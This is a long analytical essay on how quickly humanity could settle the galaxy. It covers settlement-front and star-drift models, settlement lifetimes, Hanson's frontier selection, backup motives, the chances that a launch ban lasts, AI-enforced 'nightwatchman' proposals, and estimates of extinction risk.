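In this example, craft have a range of 10 light-years and travel at 1% of light speed, and settlements need 100 years to relaunch. In the first case, every system is usable, so f = 1 and η = 2.3.

A settlement has a 91% chance, given by 1 − e^(−πη/3), of having an unsettled usable system within range and ahead of the front. If it does, it launches after 100 years. Otherwise it waits an average of 13,800 years for a star to drift into range. The average wait is therefore 0.91 × 100 + 0.09 × 13,800, or about 1,340 years. This is longer than the average hop, which covers 7.5 light-years in 750 years. Averaged over hops of different lengths, the front moves at 35% of the craft's speed and crosses the galaxy in about 28 million years.

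If only one system in ten is usable, η = 0.23. The chance of having a suitable target falls to 21%, and the wait for a new one rises to 138,000 years. The craft alone would advance the front at only about 20 kilometres per second. The fastest stars move faster than that, so the drift limit applies and the crossing takes about 300 million years.

The table adds two variations on these cases. All four use craft at 1% of light speed.

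| Usable fraction | Range | Relaunch time | η | Speed of front | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 light-years | 100 years | 2.3 | 35% of craft speed | 28 million years |
| 1 | 10 light-years | 1,000 years | 2.3 | 25% of craft speed | 39 million years |
| 0.1 | 10 light-years | 100 years | 0.23 | star drift, 100 km/s | 300 million years |
| 0.1 | 20 light-years | 100 years | 1.8 | 22% of craft speed | 45 million years |

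Taking ten times as long to relaunch adds only 11 million years, while doubling the range in the sparse case saves about 255 million. Settlers who found few usable systems would therefore gain much more from longer-lasting craft than from faster factories. Using Newman and Sagan's 138,000-year build-up as the relaunch time in the model again gives the drift limit, and the front takes 300 million years instead of the tens of billions they expected.

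Other models in which craft travel at 1% of light speed give similar results when targets are plentiful. In a simulation by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, the front moved at about a quarter of the speed of its ships and crossed the galaxy in under 50 million years (Centauri Dreams, *New Models of Galactic Expansion*, 2012). Barlow assumes that each hop covers 100 light-years and that each factory takes 1,000 years to build. The flight takes 10,000 years, so the front moves at ten-elevenths of the speed of the probes and crosses the galaxy in around 10 million years.

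### Filling in behind the front

Transforming the galaxy means settling most of its usable stars, which could in principle take much longer than reaching the far side.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues check this by dividing the age of the galaxy, roughly 10 billion years, among the 36 doublings, which allows about 270 million years for each. A deadline of one billion years allows about 27 million. With a range of 10 light-years, that is still enough time to wait for a new target as long as at least one system in 2,000 is usable. In the sparse case above, where one in ten is usable, 36 waits of 138,000 years add up to only five million years.

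The zone where settlement goes from rare to nearly complete is also thin. In the sparse case it is some tens of light-years deep, so a region fills up soon after the front reaches it. The definition of transforming the galaxy counts only usable stars, so when a smaller fraction of stars is usable, there are fewer to settle and the waits between settlements are longer.

### When settlements die

Everything so far assumes that settlements last forever. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also modeled settlements that "die", meaning that they permanently stop launching craft because of extinction, exhausted resources or loss of interest. Others can then settle the system.

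Let W be the average wait between launches and L the average lifetime of a settlement. Settlements multiply at a rate that depends on W and on how many usable systems are still empty, and they die at a rate of 1/L. The two rates balance when the occupied share of usable systems is

X = 1 − W/L

At that point, each settlement founds one successor on average. If L is shorter than W, most settlements die before founding another, and the population eventually disappears.

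In the sparse case, W is about 53,000 years, which is shorter than the wait at the front because a settlement can now send its craft in any direction. Settlements that last a million years would keep 95% of usable systems occupied. That falls to 47% if they last 100,000 years, and to zero if they last 50,000. Transforming the galaxy requires more than half, so settlements would need to last about 107,000 years on average once travel time is included, roughly ten times as long as people have farmed. If every system is usable, new targets are always close by and settlements would need to last only about 1,200 years.

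These are averages for a galaxy that already has many settlements. The first few would be much more vulnerable, because a run of bad luck could end them all. If launches and deaths happen at random and independently, a single settlement's line of descendants has a W/L chance of dying out before it becomes established. For lifetimes of 100,000 years in the sparse case, that is 53%. With ten separate first settlements, the chance that every line dies out falls to about 0.2%. So one successful launch may well not lead to lasting expansion, even where conditions favour it, but a civilisation that keeps launching is very likely to get past this stage.

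In one run of the simulations, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but had to wait about 210,000 years between launches, so the formula predicts that they would all vanish. Clusters of them survived because usable systems happened to be close together in a few places, and when one settlement died, its neighbours resettled the system. Large empty regions surrounded these clusters. A civilisation like that could last for a very long time without ever transforming the galaxy.

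### Colonies that stop sending craft

A settlement might also survive but never launch ships of its own. Landis (1998) modeled this possibility in *The Fermi Paradox*, assuming that ships have a maximum range and that each colony soon develops its own culture because messages take years to travel between stars. In the model, a new colony founds further colonies with probability P and otherwise never does.

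This is a problem in percolation theory, which researchers first developed to study how liquid seeps through porous material. Settlement keeps spreading only if P is above a critical value. If each colony has five unsettled neighbours, it will produce on average 5P colonies that go on to found others. When that number is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and expansion stops. So P has to be at least 20%, and in practice higher, because neighbouring colonies compete for the same stars. On a cubic grid, where each point has six neighbours, the critical value is about 31%.

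Well above the critical value, colonies fill nearly everything and leave small gaps enclosed by colonies that have stopped expanding. Near the critical value, settled and empty regions can be any size. In *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi (2018) also found slow growth and large voids. In a 1984 simulation, *Computer simulation of cultural drift*, random changes in what each society valued slowed the expansion, gave the settled region a ragged shape and left habitable worlds empty even near home.

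Barlow objects that this kind of grid is a poor model for probes. A factory that can send out thousands of probes has far more than five chances to produce a successor, so the critical value becomes tiny. Neighbouring factories could also detect an empty region and send more probes into it. The voids Hair and Hedman found were about 30 light-years across, far smaller than the voids that Landis's model allows.

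More fundamentally, all of these voids depend on stars staying put. Wright and colleagues point out that a wall of inactive colonies disperses as its stars drift apart, and that settled stars drift into the gaps. Stars move too fast for a void a few hundred light-years wide to keep its shape for anywhere near a billion years.

Landis's idea still matters despite drift. In the sparse case, if only one new settlement in ten ever launches anything, the average wait for a successor that will itself launch rises roughly tenfold, from 53,000 years to about 530,000. Settlements then have to last longer than that for the expansion to continue. A colony that survives without launching still counts towards transforming the galaxy, but too few others may keep launching to reach the rest.

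### How firm the 300 million years is

The 300-million-year limit comes from a version of the model in which no craft fails on the way and settlements never die, launch at every opportunity, and found new settlements exactly as capable and willing as themselves. If settlements die before the next usable star drifts past, or too few keep launching, there may be no lasting front of settlement for the moving stars to carry, and the limit no longer applies.

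The geometry is also very simple. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested their equations on boxes a few hundred light-years across, each with 10,000 usable systems, for at most 30 million simulated years. The simulated fronts matched the equations well, but the figure for the whole galaxy was extrapolated along a straight line. Real stars orbit the centre of the galaxy, and much of a star's extra speed moves it in and out around its orbit rather than steadily towards the far side. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect the features they left out to speed up settlement. The inner parts of the disc complete their orbits sooner than the outer parts, which stretches out any settled region, and stars from the halo, the sparse cloud around the disc, pass through at high speed.

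Wright and colleagues did consider these effects in a rougher estimate. They assumed ships travelling at 30 kilometres per second, a launch every 10,000 years, a range of 33 light-years and no technical progress, and concluded that settling the galaxy would take between 100 million and a billion years. The top of that range leaves no margin before a billion-year deadline, but craft travelling at 1% of light speed with plenty of usable targets would finish long before it.

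Some of the models' assumptions probably make settlement too slow. Assuming that travel range and speed stay fixed for hundreds of millions of years is very pessimistic about technology. Settlements would also expand at different rates, and the fastest would found most of the new ones, so the front would tend to move at their pace rather than the average.

A more worrying assumption is that settlements fail independently. Wright and colleagues argue that no ruler, war or economic collapse could extend across colonies that need many years to exchange messages. This is persuasive for separate human societies, but less so for self-replicating probes, which might all inherit the same design flaw.

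The probes' makers might also give them a shared way to stop multiplying. Under Barlow's scheme, the first factories would request permission from Earth every 100 years to continue. If they received none for 1,000 years, they would pass on an order to stop building probes. Barlow proposes this in case humanity dies out or loses interest. His probes could travel 10 light-years in 1,000 years.

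## Who would go, and whether anyone could stop them

Models of a spreading settlement front assume that someone wants to launch and that no one stops them. Under the first claim, humanity has "some incentive" to go, but it might still not go, even if it is able to.

### Only one group has to go

Most people may never want to leave the solar system, but that hardly matters if a small minority can leave without them. Suppose N groups each have an independent chance q of sending a craft that starts a lasting settlement. The chance that none does is (1 − q)^N. With a million groups and a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, that is about 0.005%.

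A million groups with the means to launch isn't many over a billion years, since that is only one country, company or religious movement every thousand years. For there to be an even chance that none of them goes, each group's chance of going would have to be as low as 1 in 1.4 million.

Hart used similar reasoning in 1975, when he argued that aliens would have reached Earth if they existed. Perhaps the inhabitants of a planet around Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later, or any later generation, might have been interested. An explanation based on lack of interest has to cover every generation of every species. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking an explanation that could be true of one culture at one time and applying it to every culture at all times.

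Only part of this argument carries over to humanity, because we are a single species. But Wright and colleagues also apply it within a species. They say European culture before the 15th century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but groups within Europe managed it twice.

The long delay in messages between stars is a good reason to expect settlers to make independent choices once settlement is under way. It matters little for the first launch, because everyone will still be in one solar system, and a radio message from Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours.

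### Selection at the frontier

Once there are several colonies, competition may favour those that move on fastest. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonies that grow at "oases" such as stars and then send out "seeds", many of which die on the way. The number of seeds from one colony that survive to reach the next oasis is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony has for seeds when it launches, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive.

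Suppose G is above 1 at the leading edge. Some colonies there could launch a little sooner, or send their seeds a little farther, and still leave at least one successor each. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until G falls to 1. Each colony at the front then launches a great many seeds, of which one survives on average.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody enforces property rights to unsettled stars, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to work. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the last assumption. Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, but craft that travel very long distances would need few generations, so competition might favour different strategies.

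Two of Hanson's results are in tension with the first claim. His fastest colonists don't stay long, and his model allows for large quiet regions behind the colonization front, with vast unused resources and the occasional untouched star like ours. Such a galaxy would not count as transformed. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson does expect somebody to use the leftover resources eventually, but on cosmological timescales.

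Hanson also found that, in the cases he could solve, colonists who want as many descendants at the frontier as possible shouldn't launch until growth at home slows down. So even the people most eager to fill the galaxy might have a reason to wait.

### Sending backups

Selection among colonies can't explain why anyone would found the first one. Sergey Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, proposes a motive that almost any civilisation could share, which is to keep a copy of itself somewhere else. Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, argues that this becomes cheap once AI can run, repair and extend an industry in space without help from Earth. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. Sending backups is then rational whenever

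pV > c

- p is the chance, per billion years, that a disaster in one place would destroy or reset the civilisation if it had no backup elsewhere.
- V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and living things.
- c is the cost of the backup programme, as a fraction of the civilisation's energy budget.

V and c must be in the same units to be compared, and energy is the easiest choice. Ivliev imagines sending one 10 kg probe a year at 1% of light speed, for 10,000 years, to the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. Together, the probes would carry about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, which is less than two days of today's world electricity supply. If p is 1%, the programme is worthwhile for a civilisation that values its survival at more than about half a year of that supply. For a single 500-tonne craft, V would have to exceed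 about two years' worth, and almost anyone would put it higher than that.

The formula is too simple. It leaves out the chance that the backup fails, so p should be multiplied by the chance that it works. It also leaves out cheaper options, such as a self-sufficient colony elsewhere in the solar system, which would protect against many of the same disasters. Finally, it has no term for harm that the backup might do, which a government worried about its colonies would consider the biggest drawback.

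But even if the formula is right, it justifies only a few launches, far fewer than transforming the galaxy would take. If five independent sites each have a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. A sixth site would add very little protection, and the hundred-billionth would add practically none. Ivliev expects "quiet" expansion under tight control, with between a million and a billion sites after a few million years. Even a billion sites would reach less than 1% of the galaxy's stars. Some of his other motives, such as studying living planets up close, might take probes farther.

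### Reasons to stay at home

Most migrants in the past moved to places much like the ones they had left. They could breathe the air, plant their crops and eat at least some of the animals, and they needed special equipment only for the journey. Nowhere else in the solar system is like that, and nobody has found such a place around another star. The bottom of the ocean would be easier to live on than Mars, but people are not rushing to settle it. So humanity's spread across the Earth is weak evidence that people would want to spread across the galaxy.

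This is a strong argument against mass emigration, but it applies less to machines, which need metal and energy rather than air and soil. Ivliev adds that machines can lie dormant for very long periods and that their makers can accept losing many of them. The argument also doesn't rule out small groups with unusual reasons for going.

A different objection is that the growth needed to fill a galaxy can't last. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that people who expect aliens to have spread everywhere assume exponential growth, modeled on humanity's spread across Earth. But exponential growth eventually uses up resources faster than nature supplies them, and then either ends in collapse, as may have happened on Easter Island, or gives way to slower growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as evidence that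 intelligent people don't always expand exponentially. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) connects their idea with ecological economics.

Newman and Sagan noticed that a civilisation's growth can outrun even expansion at the speed of light, a limit Colin McInnes called the "light cage". If the civilisation's use of resources grows by a fraction g each year, the radius r of the sphere that supplies them must increase by gr/3 a year. At 2% growth, the edge of the sphere would have to move faster than light once the radius passed 150 light-years. McInnes suggests that the civilisation would then either collapse or deliberately stop growing.

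Wright and colleagues agree that exponential growth has to end, but they don't see why that should stop settlement, since growth could slow down and a collapse need not spread between stars. They compare colonies to the first bands of people who left Africa. Any one band might exhaust its land, but their number could keep rising while there was empty land within walking distance. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) also points out that McInnes himself considered a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier and holds steady further in. If such a civilisation is feasible, the light cage doesn't confine anyone.

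In any case, the sustainability argument does little damage to the claim about humanity. Haqq-Misra and Baum wanted to explain why slow-growing aliens might not have reached us yet, and they say plainly that a slower-growing humanity could still colonise space. With a billion years available, a society of constant size that launches a ship every 10,000 years is fast enough. (Falling birth rates matter more to whether humanity survives until it can launch.)

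Advanced civilisations might also lose interest in the outside world. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, as Ivliev describes it, they turn inward, towards denser and more efficient computation. Distance would handicap them, because the answer to a question sent to a computer at Proxima Centauri would take at least eight and a half years to arrive. Ivliev replies that a civilisation packed into one place is vulnerable to a local disaster, so it should still keep copies elsewhere unless it faces no such risk or doesn't care about surviving. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody would ever launch, but a civilisation that kept a few distant copies and did everything else at home would not have transformed the galaxy.

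Hanson (2003) objected more broadly to Robert Bradbury's similar suggestion that advanced life would come to prefer being invisible and staying put. Hanson accused Bradbury of projecting his own desires onto everyone else. He argued that the preferences that produce the most descendants become dominant in the long run, and that only "unified control" could prevent that.

Civilisations might also prefer to wait. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of some animals. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, so a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might save its resources until the universe is far colder. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this works only if a computer has to dump its waste entropy into the background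 of space. Today's universe has other places to put it, and they don't get better with time. Even if the physics is right, a civilisation that planned to wait should still leave home early to collect fuel, because stars burn it whether or not anyone is using it.

In May 2026 Sergey Popov published the newest of these arguments, that AI rationality could explain the Fermi paradox, in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilisations to become too complex for people to manage and to hand their biggest decisions to AI. A rational AI would see little point in expanding across the galaxy, because the main motives for it are irrational. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* lists these motives as romance, conquest and prestige.

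Ivliev accepts that an AI adviser might reject a galactic empire, but he asks why it would refuse to make backups. The rational choice depends on the goal, and an adviser working for people who want their descendants to survive should recommend whatever best protects them. He also argues that AI wouldn't give everyone the same values, so some civilisations would still choose to go.

Ivliev's logic is right, but his reply is weaker for a single civilisation than for a galaxy of separate ones. If a million human groups all consult AI systems that companies have trained in similar ways, they might all get the same advice, in which case their decisions would not be independent.

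### When one decision covers everyone

A small change to the first calculation shows how much depends on independence. Let b be the probability that something stops every group at once. The chance that nobody ever launches is then

b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^N

With a million groups, the second term is close to zero, so the chance that nobody goes is almost exactly b. If b is 20%, that chance is 20%, and having a thousand times as many groups would not reduce it. The 0.005% figure came from assuming b was zero.

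Shared advice is one thing that could stop everyone, but groups can ignore advice. A government with authority over the whole solar system could forbid launches and enforce the ban. Hanson (2008) had already written that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he explains why they might coordinate to prevent expansion altogether. (The essay also speculates that UFOs might come from aliens who did so, but the argument about humanity doesn't depend on this.)

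Hanson thinks much stronger global government is likely over the coming centuries, given the trend so far. Bands of foragers enforced their own norms, farming societies did the same on a larger scale, and the modern world already coordinates many of its rules globally. Most people seem to want more regulation of big problems, and those who think about the distant future often want it most. They worry about unchecked economic competition, overpopulation, and descendants whose values drift far from ours. Artificial life would make these problems more urgent because it could evolve much faster than people do.

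Even if a world government got all this under control, an independent colony could undo its work. The colony could let its population explode or its values drift, and its industries might eventually outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. Hanson doubts that tightly controlling colonies would work as an alternative to banning them. A colony can't wait years for approval of each decision, and its people can't take part in government on equal terms without slowing everything down. One commenter on the essay argues that a garrison stationed with a governor 25 light-years away would have little reason to keep obeying, because reinforcements would take generations to arrive.

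One lasting failure would also defeat the policy, because the descendants of a single colony that escaped control and expanded could fill the galaxy however well the others behaved. This risk grows with the number of colonies, their distance from one another and their technology. Hanson concludes that a government that cared enough about its rules might therefore be strongly tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable limit.

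In Crawford's summary, the political scientist Daniel Deudney also worries that expansion into space risks interplanetary conflict that could destroy civilisation, and totalitarian government on Earth and beyond. Crawford takes these dangers seriously but would deal with them through stronger institutions, beginning with the United Nations or a World Space Agency and leading eventually to a federation of worlds. A federation is plausible within the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours, but would be much harder to run between stars.

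### More settlements, more ways to end everything

The usual argument for spreading out is that it makes humanity safer. Wright and colleagues point out that a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate Earth after a war or an asteroid impact, and that settlements around other stars would survive a disaster involving the Sun. The argument is clearly right for any danger that stays in one place.

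Some dangers might spread from place to place. One is a self-replicating probe designed to destroy every civilisation it finds. A more exotic one is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying all matter it reached. Nobody could see it coming, and distance would only delay its arrival at other settlements.

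If a single star system could cause something like this, disaster would look almost certain, by the same calculation that made a launch look almost certain. Suppose 100 billion settled systems each have a 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) chance per year of setting off the disaster. The galaxy would then last about 10,000 years on average. For the galaxy to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, each system's yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 10²⁰.

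The argument depends on physics allowing a colony to destroy everything, which it may not. Wright and colleagues also doubt that hostile probes could clear a galaxy, because distant colonies would have had up to millions of years to improve their technology before the probes arrived. But a government that saw a 5% chance that some colony would one day be able to destroy everything might well decide that settling the galaxy wasn't worth it. In Ivliev's terms, the harm from backups would then outweigh the protection they offer.

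*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a middle course between banning interstellar settlement and leaving it unrestricted. The idea comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Every craft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligence that enforces a short list of rules, such as not seizing other people's resources, not destroying the universe and not creating suffering on an astronomical scale. This "nightwatchman" would always be more powerful than the colony it watched over. It would monitor large factories and new AI systems, and it would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Within those rules, the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked.

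If this worked, it would answer Hanson's objection that distant colonies escape control, because the controller would travel with them and wouldn't need orders from home. A government with reliable nightwatchmen would have much less reason to ban settlement. But Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules might be impossible to change later. Identical nightwatchmen could all share a fault, but varying the designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules. It would also accept delaying the first probes until people had agreed on the rules.

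### How long a ban would have to last

A temporary ban would barely weaken the claim that humanity would transform the galaxy within a billion years. Craft at 1% of light speed need between 28 million and 300 million years to cross the galaxy, so a ban would have to last between about 700 million and 970 million years to make them miss the deadline. A ban of 100 million years, 300 times as long as our species has existed, would probably only delay the transformation.

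To have an even chance of lasting 700 million years, a ban would need a chance of failing of at most about 1 in a billion each year. No human institution is anywhere near that reliable. Even if such bans lasted 10,000 years on average, one would have practically no chance of lasting the full 700 million.

The odds aren't quite that bad for the government, because a ban that lapsed might be restored before anyone managed to leave. Suppose a ban lapses once every ten million years, and each lapse gives someone a 5% chance of getting away for good. There would be about 70 lapses in 700 million years, and the chance that nobody escaped would be about 3%. The authorities could also go after anyone who left. A craft that has been travelling at 1% of light speed for a century is only one light-year away, and a pursuer at 10% of light speed would catch it in about 11 years. After several thousand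 years, though, there might be many settlements to find.

Enforcement would be easiest while launches are large and conspicuous, since it would be very difficult to hide the launch of a 500-tonne starship at 1% of light speed. It would be much harder if replicators ever became tiny. A 10 kg probe moving at 100 kilometres per second has not much more kinetic energy than the electricity a typical American home uses in a year. Another commenter on Hanson's essay notes that people escape even from North Korea, the country with the strictest emigration rules, and asks what kind of tyranny could reduce the number of escapes to zero forever.

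Only an AI enforcer could plausibly maintain a ban on launches for a billion years. Software can correct errors in its own rules, so it need not drift as human institutions do. Forethought thinks that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software might one day make such a system perfectly reliable, though nobody could build one today. If people could amend its rules, the ban would last only as long as they wanted it, and within a billion years the brightening Sun would give them a new reason to reconsider. If they couldn't, one generation would have decided for all its descendants. The enforcer would have to be in place before the first successful launch, because afterwards it would need to track down every copy that the escaped craft had made.

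## Surviving long enough to leave, without AI

Leaving aside the danger from AI, humanity's chance of surviving long enough to launch a starship depends on the risk of extinction in each century and how many centuries it takes to develop one.

The hazard rate is the chance of extinction per unit of time, given survival up to then. If it stays at r per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is

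(1 − r)^n

Suppose r is 1 in 10,000. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so the chance of surviving them all on one planet is about e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. But the chance of surviving 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, is 99%. If r is 1 in 6, the chance of surviving even ten centuries is 16%.

A civilisation that can launch in 500 years has to survive on its home planet for only those 500 years of the billion. If settling other stars makes later disasters survivable, the risk before departure matters far more than the risk over the whole billion years. The table gives the chance of surviving until launch for different waiting times.

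| Risk per century | 200 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 14 | 86% | 69% | 48% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 6 | 69% | 40% | 16% | 1 in 80 million |

Nobody knows how long the wait will be. Ivliev guesses 50 to 200 years until an industry in space can run itself, and one of Karnofsky's slower scenarios allows 500 years. For the first claim to have a 95% probability, each of its three factors must be about 0.98, so a two-century wait would require a risk of no more than about 1% per century.

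### Natural causes

Natural causes alone are very unlikely to kill everyone that soon. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be, given how long humans have survived. It does not add up individual risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, because any such list might leave something out.

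Their method uses the same survival formula in continuous form. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower too. It could be far below both ceilings. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

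One objection to this calculation is survivorship bias. Any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was. If a species always needed 200,000 years to develop science, a 200,000-year record of survival would be no evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own history. In the simplest model, that step is equally likely in any year. Suppose it takes a million years on average, but species typically die out after 1,000 years. The few species that reach it must do so unusually early, so their scientists would look back on roughly 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence of low risk. In this model, the ceilings less than double, however slow the step is.

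The ceilings would be wrong only if it were practically impossible to develop science early. If species like ours lasted 10,000 years on average, the chance of one lasting 200,000 would be about 1 in 500 million. For survivorship bias to explain our survival, the chance of developing science within roughly the first 10,000 years would have to be even lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that assumption far too confident. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests that such advances had no fixed timetable.

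Evidence from other species is more persuasive, because our ability to do science doesn't depend on how long they lasted. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The median species in the human family lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit Earth about once every six million years, and vast lava flows of the kind linked to several mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million. Supervolcanic eruptions are smaller and may be much more frequent, but people have lived through them. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

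Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked on the fossil calculation, estimates natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. At that rate a species would last a million years on average, which fits the fossil record well.

These ceilings apply only to dangers that have not grown. The risk researcher Seth Baum has warned that the fossil record doesn't capture how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation (reported in *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). For example, a new disease can now travel by plane, and a government might mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack. But if modern conditions more than double a natural risk, most of the resulting risk is human-made.

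### Human-made dangers

Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are too new for a similar calculation, but Ord estimated such risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He gave nuclear war and climate change each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example under a dictatorship that never ends.

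Ord put the total risk of catastrophe at 1 in 6, with AI the largest part at 1 in 10. Without AI, the risk is 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or about 7%, if the risks are independent. That is the 1 in 14 row of the table, about seven times too high for the first claim to be inevitable. The chance of extinction alone would be lower, because some of the catastrophes Ord counts would leave people alive.

These numbers are subjective judgements. Ord says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes gave a similar total, also subjective, of a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

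The estimate for engineered pandemics matters most because it accounts for nearly half of the 7%. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, everywhere people live, and kill or sterilise them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this. Engineered organisms might be worse. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. Immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to stop them.

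Nuclear war could kill billions without coming close to killing everyone. One team of climate modellers estimates that smoke from a war between Russia and the United States would block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Another team expects much less soot and a milder effect. Still, even a small chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction can make the risk greater than the natural one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year was, by his estimate, at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest upper limit on the annual risk of natural extinction.

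Ord updated his views in *The Precipice Revisited* in early 2024 but gave no new figures for these three risks. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming emissions cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. He still knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, but he expected the arsenals to grow.

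His evidence on pandemics was mixed. Several covid vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected the first to take at least two. But some scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them, and language models were making it easier for others to learn how.

One disaster could also make the next one worse. A world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid or contain a new disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find extinction more plausible from such combinations than from most single causes, though they still think it would be very hard to bring about. They think technologies nobody has invented yet may be the greatest direct risk, which is also the hardest to estimate.

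### Collapse and recovery

A civilisation can collapse without its species dying out. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* defines collapse as a drastic, long-lasting fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity across essentially the whole world. After such a collapse, the first claim would depend on whether the survivors' descendants could eventually build starships.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez thinks such a collapse probably wouldn't lead fairly directly to extinction, because some regions would escape the worst effects. She argued in an interview that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). At 1% growth a year, 300 people would become eight billion in about 1,700 years, or in about 17,000 years at 0.1%.

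Having many scattered groups also makes extinction less likely. If 80 groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, independently, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 4,600. But their fates might not be independent, since years of failed harvests could starve most of them at once. Rodriguez calls her work a first step towards understanding the problem, and it leaves out the chance that survivors never industrialise again.

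The survivors would have less easily accessible fuel than the first industrial societies did. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since used up much of the world's most accessible coal and oil. But the survivors would find huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium in the ruins, and perhaps books explaining how to use them. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil's steel industry, and rivers can drive machines and generators. Industry would be hard to scale up, because making charcoal takes a lot of forest, and making cement, glass and fertiliser in large quantities takes a lot of energy. A second industrial revolution looks possible but slower, and nobody can say with confidence that it would get as far as spaceflight.

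With a billion years available, a slow recovery would reduce humanity's chances only a little. At Ord's natural rate, a delay of 10,000 years adds about a 1% chance of extinction, and a delay of 100,000 years about 10%. The rate might be higher while the survivors were few, and they would have to get through the dangers of advanced technology again.

Suppose each industrial age ends in a successful launch with probability a, or in permanent failure with probability e. Otherwise it collapses and another one follows. If the probabilities stay the same each time, the chance that someone eventually launches is

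a / (a + e)

If each age has a 50% chance of launch, a 10% chance of permanent failure and a 40% chance of a collapse followed by another attempt, the chance of an eventual launch is 83%. If scarce fuel cut the chance of launch to 20% in every later age, with failure still at 10%, the overall chance would fall to 77%. Collapse is therefore much less damaging to the first claim than extinction, because humanity might recover and try again, even if later attempts are harder.

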